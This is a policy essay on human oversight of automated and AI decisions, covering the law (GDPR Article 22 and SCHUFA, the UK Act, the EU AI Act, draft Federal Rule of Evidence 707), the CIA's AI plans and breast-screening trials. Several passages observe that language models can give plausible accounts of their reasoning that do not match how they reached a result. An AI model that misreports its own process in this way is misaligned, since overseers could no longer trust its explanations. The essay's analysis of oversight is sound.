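Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they rely on oversight that, according to the evidence, people cannot do well. Green argues that the policies also legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the human reviewer, and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

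A questionable tool can seem acceptable because a person reviews its output. In the 2016 case of Eric Loomis, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing even though the company kept its method secret, partly because judges were free to disagree with the score. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after facial-recognition software matched his face to an image of a thief. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had done too little to check the match, but that did not explain why the department was using the software in that way.

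Green proposes putting most of the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting a tool for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Green's rule would let an agency rely on a reviewer only if the reviewer helps, which makes it a better test than asking whether a reviewer exists. Oversight sometimes works, as it did in Allegheny County, where child-welfare workers caught many of their tool's errors.

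The proposal has weaknesses. An intelligence agency cannot publish the details of a secret tool, so a parliamentary committee or an inspector with security clearance would have to stand in for the public. A majority could also approve a tool that treats a minority badly, and its vote would give the tool more legitimacy than a reviewer could. In Bovens's terms, approval beforehand is mainly a form of control, because accountability concerns what someone has already done. A tool that passed review in January may have a new version, more cases and fewer reviewers by December, so the agency also needs to answer for the tool's results after adoption.

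### What a signature is worth

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, makes a more radical argument about language-model agents that analyse and combine battlefield intelligence. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A commander might ask such an agent which of several trucks holds a hostage. The agent could decide which cameras to use, how to interpret conflicting reports, how to divide the task and when to get help from a person. It could also use its memory of earlier missions, so it might give different answers in two situations that looked identical to the commander.

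Davidovic sets a modest standard for human judgement, which is that a person's judgement should be an important part of the explanation for why a missile hit one target and not another. Davidovic argues that the person's judgement no longer meets this standard when an agent has selected and interpreted the evidence, and that a final sign-off is then "little more than window-dressing".

The argument depends heavily on a comparison with a prosecutor. A police officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings charges. The officer's omission explains the mistake much better than the prosecutor's signature does.

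One reply Davidovic considers is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic answers that their intentions no longer explain the outcome once the agent can set its own intermediate goals and change its plan. Another reply is that people could monitor the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks the agent would process too much for anyone to follow without another AI tool, and that the monitors would then be judging whether the agent was working properly instead of whether the target was right.

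Other people select the evidence for almost every senior decision, so selection alone cannot make a signature meaningless. Suppose the prosecutor instead receives the whole file, including the video, and has a day to study it. If the prosecutor still brings charges, the prosecutor's judgement explains the mistake, even if the officer wrote a misleading summary. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship were also at the end of the process, but they examined the underlying intelligence.

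Access to the evidence is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't have time to read it. Suppose an agent reads 50,000 items and shows the reviewer 40. At a minute each, the other 49,960 would take more than 800 hours to read. The reviewer could read a random 300 of them in five hours, but even if none was relevant, almost 500 relevant items could plausibly remain among the rest, and a single item can be decisive, such as a video that proves an alibi. It would be better to spend the five hours searching for evidence against the agent's conclusion, as Heuer advises, though the reviewer would find only the kinds of evidence they thought to look for.

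The window-dressing argument is therefore convincing where reviewers cannot see the evidence or have far too much of it to check. It is much weaker for a task such as judging bias in one medical trial, where the reviewer can read the whole report. Davidovic limits the argument to certain agents used in lethal operations. Even there, an officer who has not seen the evidence could usefully decide, for example, that a 70 per cent chance of having the right target is too low, though that decision would be only as reliable as the agent's estimate.

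### Who should answer?

Forums often struggle to find out who did what in a large organisation, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. They can question the organisation as a whole, hold the person at the top responsible, treat every member as responsible, or judge each person by their own contribution. The last approach is the fairest, since a director who orders a fraud has done something very different from a statistician who only processed the data, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to apply.

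With an analytic tool, some of the hands belong to other organisations. Gitau treats the division of responsibility between doctor, developer and hospital as unresolved. Comparing what each party can prevent gives at least a partial answer:

| Who answers | What they can prevent | What they may not see | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Errors visible in the case | Patterns across cases | Taking the blame for other people's choices |
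| Employing organisation | A bad choice of tool, impossible workloads, ignored warnings | Faults inside the tool | Paying a penalty without anyone changing anything |
| Vendor | Design faults and known bugs | Local facts and how staff use the tool | Keeping error records secret |
| Certifying body | Unsafe tools coming into use | Later changes and local conditions | Giving buyers an excuse to stop checking |

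The employing organisation should usually answer first, because it chooses the tool and the reviewers and decides how much time the reviewers get. It can also demand information from the vendor, which an affected person rarely can. Its accountability does not reduce that of the others, so the hospital and the vendor may each owe a full explanation of their own part.

Vendors can see patterns that no single customer can. If 50 hospitals each report two unexplained errors a year, each hospital may blame bad luck, but the vendor has 100 reports, which may make a fault obvious. A vendor that receives such reports should have to investigate them and warn its customers. The vendor is less responsible if a hospital used the tool for a purpose the vendor had warned against.

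Certification works badly when it covers only the software. Elish describes how an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, the autopilot had not failed by that standard, so the pilots took the blame. A certifying body could avoid this by testing the tool together with typical reviewers under realistic workloads, though it could not foresee every office that might halve the reviewers' time.

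### When nobody judged the case

Suppose a benefits agency lets a tool refuse claims without an official looking at them. The agency can still be an actor in Bovens's sense, which includes organisations. It chose, tested and monitored the tool, and it can explain those choices, answer questions, pay compensation and stop using the tool. It can therefore be fully accountable for its decision to automate. Whether it can be fully accountable for an individual refusal depends on what it can tell the claimant.

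An agency can fully explain a decision made by a fixed rule even if no one has judged the case. In Robodebt, the department could have told people exactly how it had averaged their income, and any outsider could have tested that explanation and found the flaw. The scheme lacked a good justification and officials willing to listen, and a clear explanation would have made both failures easier to see.

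A tool that has learned from millions of cases may not provide a reason for its decision in a particular case. The agency might be able to say only that the tool is right in 98 of 100 similar cases. That may justify using it, but the two people whose claims it wrongly refused would get the same explanation as everyone else. When someone complains, an official could judge the claim afresh and give a proper reason for the new decision, but this would not explain the old one or help people who never complained.

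Defenders of the tool could reply that human reasons are unreliable too. Matthias points out that we cannot look inside other people's heads and have to infer what they know from how they behave. An official may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the original decision. This is a fair reply, so the agency should not have to prove exactly what happened inside the tool. It should still have to give a reason that fits the facts of the claim and that someone else can check. If it can do that, and an official with the power to change the result will reopen the case, the agency can be as accountable for a refusal as if an official had made the decision.

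An organisation is harder to penalise than a person. If a court fines a public agency, taxpayers pay, and Bovens notes that most European countries exempt public bodies from criminal liability. A named senior official should therefore approve the tool, receive its error reports and risk losing their post for ignoring them. That official has judged whether the tool was fit to decide claims, though not the individual claims themselves.

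An organisation cannot justify a tool by its record if it never learns which answers were right. A benefits agency can thoroughly investigate a random sample of refusals to estimate how often the tool is wrong. An intelligence agency looking for hidden weapons plants may have no equivalent check. It could describe its procedures in full and still be unable to show a parliamentary committee that relying on the tool was a good decision.

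## What do laws and professional rules require?

Few rules require an organisation to show that it was right to rely on a tool. Most regulate something easier to check, such as whether a person took part in the decision, so they still allow a tool to replace the analyst in practice. European privacy law comes closest to addressing this problem. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled that a computer-generated score can itself count as the decision if a bank relies on it heavily enough.

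### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers automated decisions. The law firm Noerr explains in *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* that people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

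The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by paying a clerk to approve every result. European regulators tried to prevent this in guidance that they revised in 2018. Under that guidance, a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Cigna's doctors, who signed refusals without opening the files, would have failed that test in Europe.

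Credit agencies seemed to have a stronger argument that Article 22 did not apply to them. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a bank refused a loan to a person the court called OQ, SCHUFA disclosed the score and its general method, but not how much weight it gave each fact. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. If that were right, Article 22 might have applied to neither SCHUFA nor the bank, because SCHUFA's automated processing would not have been a decision and the bank could say that a member of staff had made the decision.

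In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two of the court's reasons, that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in people's legal protection and that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judgment did not ban credit scoring, and it left a German court to decide whether a German statute gave SCHUFA a valid exception.

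The judgment therefore applies to one form of de facto replacement, though the court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score for this to count. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications from people with low scores. One refuses 990. The other has its staff examine payslips and refuses 700. The first bank almost certainly draws strongly on the score, while the second could reasonably argue that its staff decide.

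A court can apply the judgment without deciding whether the bank was right to refuse the loans. If the bank almost always follows a score, that score determines who gets a loan, however accurate it is, and applicants should still be able to contest it.

Article 22 covers only decisions about individual people. It does not apply to an analysis of how a brake could fail, whether a medical trial is biased or what is happening at a chemical plant, even though a mistake in any of these could kill people. The judgment concerned a score that one company gave to another. Courts would probably reason similarly about a score that an organisation produces for its own staff, but the gap that worried the CJEU is smaller there, because the same organisation produces the score and makes the final decision.

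### What the organisation has to explain

In a second case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to enough explanation to understand and challenge the decision.

SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, from a British society for technology lawyers, describes what might meet that standard. The organisation has to describe the procedure and principles it applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The organisation could also say how much different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that three years at the same address instead of one would have raised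 the score from 580 to 620, enough for a loan. An applicant who has lived there for four years would then know what to correct.

An organisation can produce this kind of explanation even for a tool whose inner workings nobody understands, by changing one fact and running the tool again. But changing one fact at a time can mislead when facts interact. A refusal may depend on a pair of facts, and a tool that uses 30 facts about a person has 435 possible pairs to test, in addition to the 30 single facts.

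The explanation must also match how the decision was made. In the Austrian case, the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer did not match the result of its assessment. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the company had to explain the procedure it had actually used. This rule is useful for language models, which can write a plausible account of an analysis that has little to do with how they produced it.

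Customers have a right to this explanation only if the decision was automated. A company owes them less information if it can persuade a court that a person made the decision, so it has a reason to keep a reviewer even if the reviewer adds nothing. Green's warning that human oversight can make a flawed tool look legitimate applies here too.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The change would have let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the same decision. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have agreed, since EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the change no longer appeared in a draft compromise by the Council of the EU, where those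 governments negotiate. That draft is not law, and the European Parliament must also agree to any change to the GDPR.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

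This wording fits cases where a tool has replaced the analyst in practice well. A reviewer who approves every refusal without reading it is involved, but not meaningfully. However, the Act sets no method for measuring meaningful involvement, and an override rate alone is not enough to establish it.

The consequences are milder than in the EU. British organisations can generally make significant decisions by machine, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. An organisation that admits its reviewers add nothing can often continue if it offers these safeguards. This is an improvement in that it removes much of the incentive to pretend that a person decided, but people can no longer expect a human decision by default. They have to notice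 a mistake and ask for human intervention, and most of Cigna's patients were not expected to do that.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and courts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of "automation bias", interpret the output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

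Article 14 names automation bias, which is progress, but Skitka's second cockpit experiment showed that making people aware of the bias does little to reduce it. An organisation could teach its overseers about the bias, document the training and still have reviewers who miss everything the tool leaves out. The article does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

The Act is stricter about tools that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although there are exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The second check will add little if both people mistake the same lookalikes for a match.

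Developers can also avoid the high-risk rules for a tool that performs only a "preparatory task", unless it profiles people. A program that summarises files for a benefits officer might qualify. If its summary left out a doctor's letter, the officer could refuse the claim without knowing the letter existed. The CJEU refused to treat SCHUFA's score as mere preparation, but a developer could more easily argue that a summary is preparatory, because it does not recommend anything.

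The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging and Cigna's code matching would probably fall outside it, even though both did serious analytic work. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

*EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains that amendments published in July delayed these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The dates were moved partly because the technical standards that developers need were behind schedule.

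Older systems get more time, and some may never have to comply. If a developer puts a credit-scoring tool on the market in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only if it is later substantially modified. A tool for a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not it has been modified. A private lender could therefore use an old tool for years without the protections required of a newer one, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to its decisions.

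### Machine evidence in American courts

In US federal courts, Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied. The same requirements cover any tool the expert used.

The gap appears when no expert testifies. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition system and has no idea how it works. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to propose a new Rule 707, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The rule would have required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the standards of Rule 702 whenever a human witness giving the same evidence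 would have had to meet them. The published text, reproduced in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, made an exception for "simple scientific instruments".

Under Rule 707, the party relying on the machine would have had to show that it was reliable before the jury saw the result. This is close to the opposite of the English presumption that computers work properly, which helped to convict the sub-postmasters.

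Many lawyers supported the aim but disliked the wording. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, complained that the rule would cover technology whose results courts admit every day and would cause separate disputes about it (AAJ, 2026). The objection is serious because a lawyer with a weak case could dispute a reliable speed camera's results to cause delay and expense. By contrast, the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

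Other critics said there was no problem to solve. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for a January hearing, one witness called it improbable that anyone would risk offering such evidence without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that this was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Both sides could be right about different tools. A company suing for millions has good reason to hire an expert to defend its model, while a police officer may treat a face match as routine.

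The committee redrafted the rule in response. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, makes the party warn its opponent in advance, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The draft note to judges lists further things to check, including the following:

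- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances
- whether the system's records allow someone to audit or reproduce the result
- whether independent experts have evaluated the system
- whether the other side has enough information about how it works

The second item matters more than it may seem, because testing a tool for one use may reveal little about how it performs in another. Suppose a face-matching system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000. That error rate is excellent for comparing a suspect with one photograph, but a search of a million photographs would produce about ten false matches.

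Limiting the rule to AI answers the complaint about breadth, but it could exclude the kind of evidence the rule was designed for, which sub-postmasters could not challenge. The draft defines AI as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". A prosecutor could argue that an accounting program such as Horizon only does sums, so the rule does not apply to it.

In May 2026, the committee decided not to seek further public comment yet. In June, the Standing Committee, which supervises it, sent the rule back for more study. By then, any version was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026) reports that the drafters also wanted time to consider a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and to hear from lawyers and technologists.

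They scheduled that discussion for October, and the committee is due to meet in Boston on the 15th, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that includes companies and defence lawyers, suggested that the symposium consider whether the other side can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The question matters because, even if a court decides that a tool is reliable enough for the jury to see its output, the jury still has to decide how much weight to give it.

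The law professor Jeffrey Bellin offered a different solution that month. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces a summary of his proposal. No current rule squarely stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a friend had told the officer the same thing, the rule against hearsay would generally keep it out. Bellin would extend that rule to statements by AI and use its existing exceptions to decide what to admit. Courts already know this framework, but Furman's report had suggested that hearsay law was a poor fit because its usual remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, which is impossible with a program.

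Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November, officials were moving towards shelving the whole project. They faced complaints about the burden on lawyers, could not easily define AI and feared that technology would outpace their rules.

Even a good version of Rule 707 would have dealt with only part of the problem, because it would not have applied if an expert signed the tool's report. Existing law does let the other side ask that expert how long they spent checking it. A few such questions under oath might reveal, sooner than any audit would, that the expert reviewed the report in name only. But most criminal defendants never get to ask them, because they plead guilty before trial, as Jo Hamilton did.

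### Standards that professions set themselves

Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015 with technical amendments in 2022, sets rules for analysis at American intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain their uncertainty. The directive also defines common terms for probability, such as "likely" (55 to 80 per cent) and "very likely" (80 to 95 per cent).

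These standards would make the disagreement about the invented chemical plant much clearer. Leaving aside the shortage, the sceptical analyst's odds of 10 to 9 on a hidden site amount to a probability of about 53 per cent, which the directive calls a "roughly even chance". The trusting analyst's odds of 27 to 5 make maintenance 84 per cent probable, or "very likely". Each would have to explain how far the conclusion depended on believing state media, so a minister who read both reports could see why they differed.

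The directive sets standards for the finished report but does not specify who must do the analysis. A language model can easily write that something is "very likely" when nobody has estimated the probability. The duty to describe methods, if read strictly, would require a report to disclose that a chatbot had identified a ship's cargo. If the directive applied to the false report about the Chinese ship, that report's apparent failure to mention AI was probably a breach. But a supervisor who checked only for the right headings and phrases would have passed the report.

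Organisations that produce medical and other evidence reviews address AI more directly. In a 2025 joint position, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence stated that a review's authors remain responsible for it, including for their decision to use AI. Authors should use AI under human supervision, and only if they can show that it will not undermine the review's rigour. They should report any tool that makes or suggests judgements, such as one that proposes risk-of-bias ratings, but need not report a spelling checker.

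This helps readers see where the ratings came from and check any they doubt against the trial report. It does not show how closely the authors checked the tool. A team could truthfully declare its tool and report that two people had checked every rating, even if those two had accepted all the ratings in an afternoon. Authors also have to decide for themselves what makes a tool good enough, which is hard when trained raters agree so little about bias.

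In 2011, two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the models that banks use to make decisions. It called for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. Such people need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to make managers act. A reviewer would not qualify if their bonus depended on launching the model or if nobody read their reports.

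The challengers examine the model as a whole, so they can find errors that they couldn't see in a single case. Suppose a model predicts that 2 per cent of 10,000 borrowers, or 200, will default, and 300 do. If defaults are independent, chance would normally move the total by about 14 either way, so the model is almost certainly wrong. An officer who reviewed the loans one by one would have seen nothing odd about most of them.

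The guidance also told banks to study the results when staff overrode a model. If overrides were frequent, or consistently improved the results, the model probably needed repair. Studying overrides in this way uses reviewers' disagreement as evidence about the model, which is more useful than only checking that reviewers were allowed to disagree. However, supervisory guidance does not bind banks as a statute would, and the method works best where a bank later learns how its decisions turned out.

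### Exemptions for secret work

Intelligence agencies do much of the analysis that is hardest to check, and many general laws do not apply to it. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. National security also falls outside the GDPR. Britain's intelligence services have a separate data protection regime that limits automated decisions, but they can claim an exemption from those limits where national security requires it.

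Privacy International's *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, a campaign group's report published on 3 November 2026, concludes that British agencies can also get exemptions from safeguards in human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, the main surveillance law, leaves serious gaps. The group wants clearer limits, including bans on some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making.

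Privacy International's legal findings are firmer than its account of what the agencies do. It thinks they probably use AI to summarise and translate material, pick out key information and profile people, but it had to rely on limited public information and examples from other countries. Outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer at one of these agencies reads the underlying material or approves the tool's output without checking it.

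Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a suspect who learned why a tool had flagged them could change their behaviour. But this risk is a poor reason to exempt the tool from testing, since an inspector with security clearance could run it on old cases without revealing its methods to the public. Without such an inspector, oversight depends mostly on standards like Directive 203, and the agencies largely check their own compliance with them.

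### What the rules test

The rules differ mainly in whether they look at a person's presence, a person's competence and power, or the tool's reliability.

| Rule | What it mainly tests | Would it expose a reviewer who accepts everything? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Whether a person or a score decides | Often, if a court learns how staff use the score |
| UK Act of 2025 | Whether human involvement is meaningful | In principle, but it sets no measure |
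| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers' competence and power, and the tool's design | Not directly |
| Draft Rule 707 | The tool's reliability | No |
| Directive 203 | The quality of the finished report | Only if the report shows signs of it |
| Evidence-synthesis position | Disclosure, supervision and a sound reason for using the tool | Probably not |
| Effective challenge | Challengers' competence and power, and the model's reliability | Sometimes, through the study of overrides |

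Presence is the easiest to prove and the least informative, because a signature is enough to prove it. Competence and power are better tests, but an organisation can demonstrate both with training records and a job description even if it gives its reviewers no time to use either. Reliability matters most to someone who wants the right answer, but it does not help someone who wants a hearing. It is also hardest to establish in fields where experts seldom find out whether they were right.

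An organisation can also satisfy one kind of rule while failing another. A benefits agency might use an excellent tool but have reviewers who only nominally check its decisions. It could then pass a reliability test but breach Article 22. At another agency, officials might carefully spend an hour on each claim but still follow a tool that is wrong a third of the time. Article 22 would probably not apply there, although claimants would be worse off than at the first agency.

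None of these rules clearly requires an organisation to measure what share of a tool's errors its reviewers catch, though that figure would best show whether the tool supports human decisions or in practice replaces them. The 2011 bank guidance came closest, as it called for banks to check whether overrides improved the results. Even banks can check this only in part, because they learn which borrowers default but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

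## When can a tool be allowed to replace the analyst?

Replacing the analyst is easiest to defend where an organisation can measure the tool's errors, correct most of them in time and bear the consequences of the rest. Screening for diabetic eye disease comes close to meeting these conditions, while judging whether a government has hidden a weapons plant does not. Tools could still take over parts of that judgement work.

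### The CIA's plans

In April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he expects AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic software to draft key judgements, edit text, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for analysts to examine. Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but he also expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

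The promise is hard to reconcile with the plan. A key judgement is a main conclusion of an intelligence report, so a tool that drafts one does some of the analysis. People might do even less of it if their job is to manage agents. An officer managing ten agents that each finish 20 drafts a day would have 2.4 minutes per draft in an eight-hour day. The officer would formally be in charge, but in practice the agents would probably have replaced the analyst.

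Accounts of the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report differ. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human was involved, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. In Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis says only that the agency used AI to generate it. An analyst can still check a report that a tool wrote entirely, so these accounts do not settle whether the tool replaced anyone.

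CIA director John Ratcliffe wants to adopt AI quickly. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes him as saying that no approach to new technology is free of risk. That is true, and the old methods carry risks too, but it does not help anyone decide which tasks to hand over to AI.

In *AI and expertise*, an article published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin treats the question as one of delegation. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, points out that intelligence is already delegated work. Policymakers cannot attend a foreign government's meetings or watch its missile sites, so they rely on an agency to gather information and make sense of it. On this view, an agency that gives analysis to a tool is passing on a job that policymakers entrusted to the agency. Agencies already divide such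 work among people policymakers never meet, so passing it on need not betray that trust. But the agency needs good grounds for believing that the tool will do the job well.

### Keeping analysts in charge

Many arguments for keeping analysts rely on what tools do badly, and these arguments weaken as tools improve. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) looks for reasons to keep analysts that would still apply if the tool were highly capable. One is that people may value taking part, because they have to answer for the result or because the work develops their skill. Another is that people sometimes discover what they want only by doing the work.

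The second reason fits intelligence analysis well. A minister might ask whether a chemical plant has closed, read a draft and realise that the important question is whether production has moved. No tool could have answered that question at the start, because the minister had not yet thought of it.

This shows that a person has to take part, but that person need not be an analyst. The minister could put the new question directly to the tool. An analyst might still help by noticing what the minister forgot to ask, but that depends on skill, and a better tool might one day do it as well.

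Some practitioners would rebuild analysis around AI but leave the judgements to people. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes replacing the finished report with a searchable record of every source and judgement. Analysts would update the record continuously and score its judgements against events. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, similarly proposes that collection, analysis and distribution happen at the same time instead of in sequence. *After the Intelligence Cycle* rules out letting AI make the judgements because a model's explanation of its reasoning may not reflect why it reached a conclusion.

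People have this weakness too, like the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared. The proposed record could also undermine the rule that only people may judge. Once an agency had scored thousands of judgements by analysts, it could run a tool on the same questions and compare the results. If the tool were far more accurate, an analyst's honest explanation of a worse answer would be a weak reason to prefer that answer. The practitioners acknowledge that they have not yet tested their approach over a long period.

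Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that human intelligence, which in this field means information from human sources, still matters. An officer who can persuade a foreign official to share secrets may be irreplaceable, but this has little bearing on who should analyse the secrets.

### Handing over whole tasks

One argument for letting a tool replace the analyst is that keeping the analyst can lead to more errors that harm people. Suppose a tool alone would miss 10 cancers in 10,000 patients, and a reviewer who sometimes overruled it would raise that number to 15. A hospital that kept the reviewer to reassure the public would harm five more patients in every 10,000. This worry is realistic, since Vaccaro's 2024 review found that adding a person lowered performance on average where the AI was better than the person.

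In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis argues that much of the resistance to delegating work to AI resembles a moral panic. Managers have always delegated because they lack time and expertise, and Spinellis thinks the task, the controls and who remains accountable matter with AI just as they do with people. Delegating to people can be dangerous. The British bank Barings, for example, collapsed in 1995 after a poorly supervised trader ran up enormous losses.

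The comparison has an important limit, because a hundred copies of a tool can all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a hundred analysts make different ones. A developer can correct all the copies at once, which nobody can do with analysts, but only after someone has noticed the fault.

Openly replacing the analyst can also be more honest than token review. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that developers promise a "human in the loop" without examining what that person can do. An agency that admits a tool made the decision cannot blame a reviewer who had two minutes to read the file. This is a strong argument against token review, but not against review that catches errors.

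### Handing over in stages

A cautious organisation could first run the tool alongside its analysts without using the tool's answers. If the tool did well, it could take over the cases where mistakes do little harm, then more serious ones. The organisation could return cases to its analysts if the error rate rose.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that oversight should depend on features of the task, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could verify the result and whether anyone could undo it. Sending an email, for example, is harder to undo than drafting one. The paper also borrows the term "span of control" from management, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise. An organisation would have to find out how many agents a person can oversee before they start missing errors.

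The CIA is already partway along such a path. Its OSIRIS platform summarises public information and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. For the later stages, Ellis gave timescales of two years to put AI coworkers in every analytic platform and ten years to introduce the teams of agents. In the reported remarks, Ellis did not mention any level of accuracy that the tools would have to reach first, and without such tests, dividing the handover into stages only slows it down.

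Success at one stage may also be a poor predictor of success at the next, because a tool that summarises newspapers well could still treat a planted document as genuine. Reversing a handover is hard once experienced analysts have left or lost their skill. An agency could reduce both problems by having analysts judge a random 5 per cent of cases without the tool, which would keep them in practice and show how well they do on the same work as the tool.

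### Breast screening without the second radiologist

The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, by Gommers and colleagues, is the best test so far of partial replacement, because the tool replaced the second radiologist for every woman except those it gave the highest risk score.

| Result | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
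| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive cancers found between screenings | 75 | 89 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 44 per cent cut in reading work is close to the maximum for this design, which can save only about half because one radiologist still reads every mammogram.

AI support narrowly passed the trial's main test. Before the trial began, the researchers had decided to accept AI support if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent in cancers found between screenings. The worst plausible result was a rise of 18 per cent. A health service willing to accept a rise of at most 10 per cent would need a larger trial.

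Screening found an additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, or about 74 among roughly 53,000 women, yet the number with cancers between screenings fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, or some of them may never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favours the first possibility because most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would help to settle the question.

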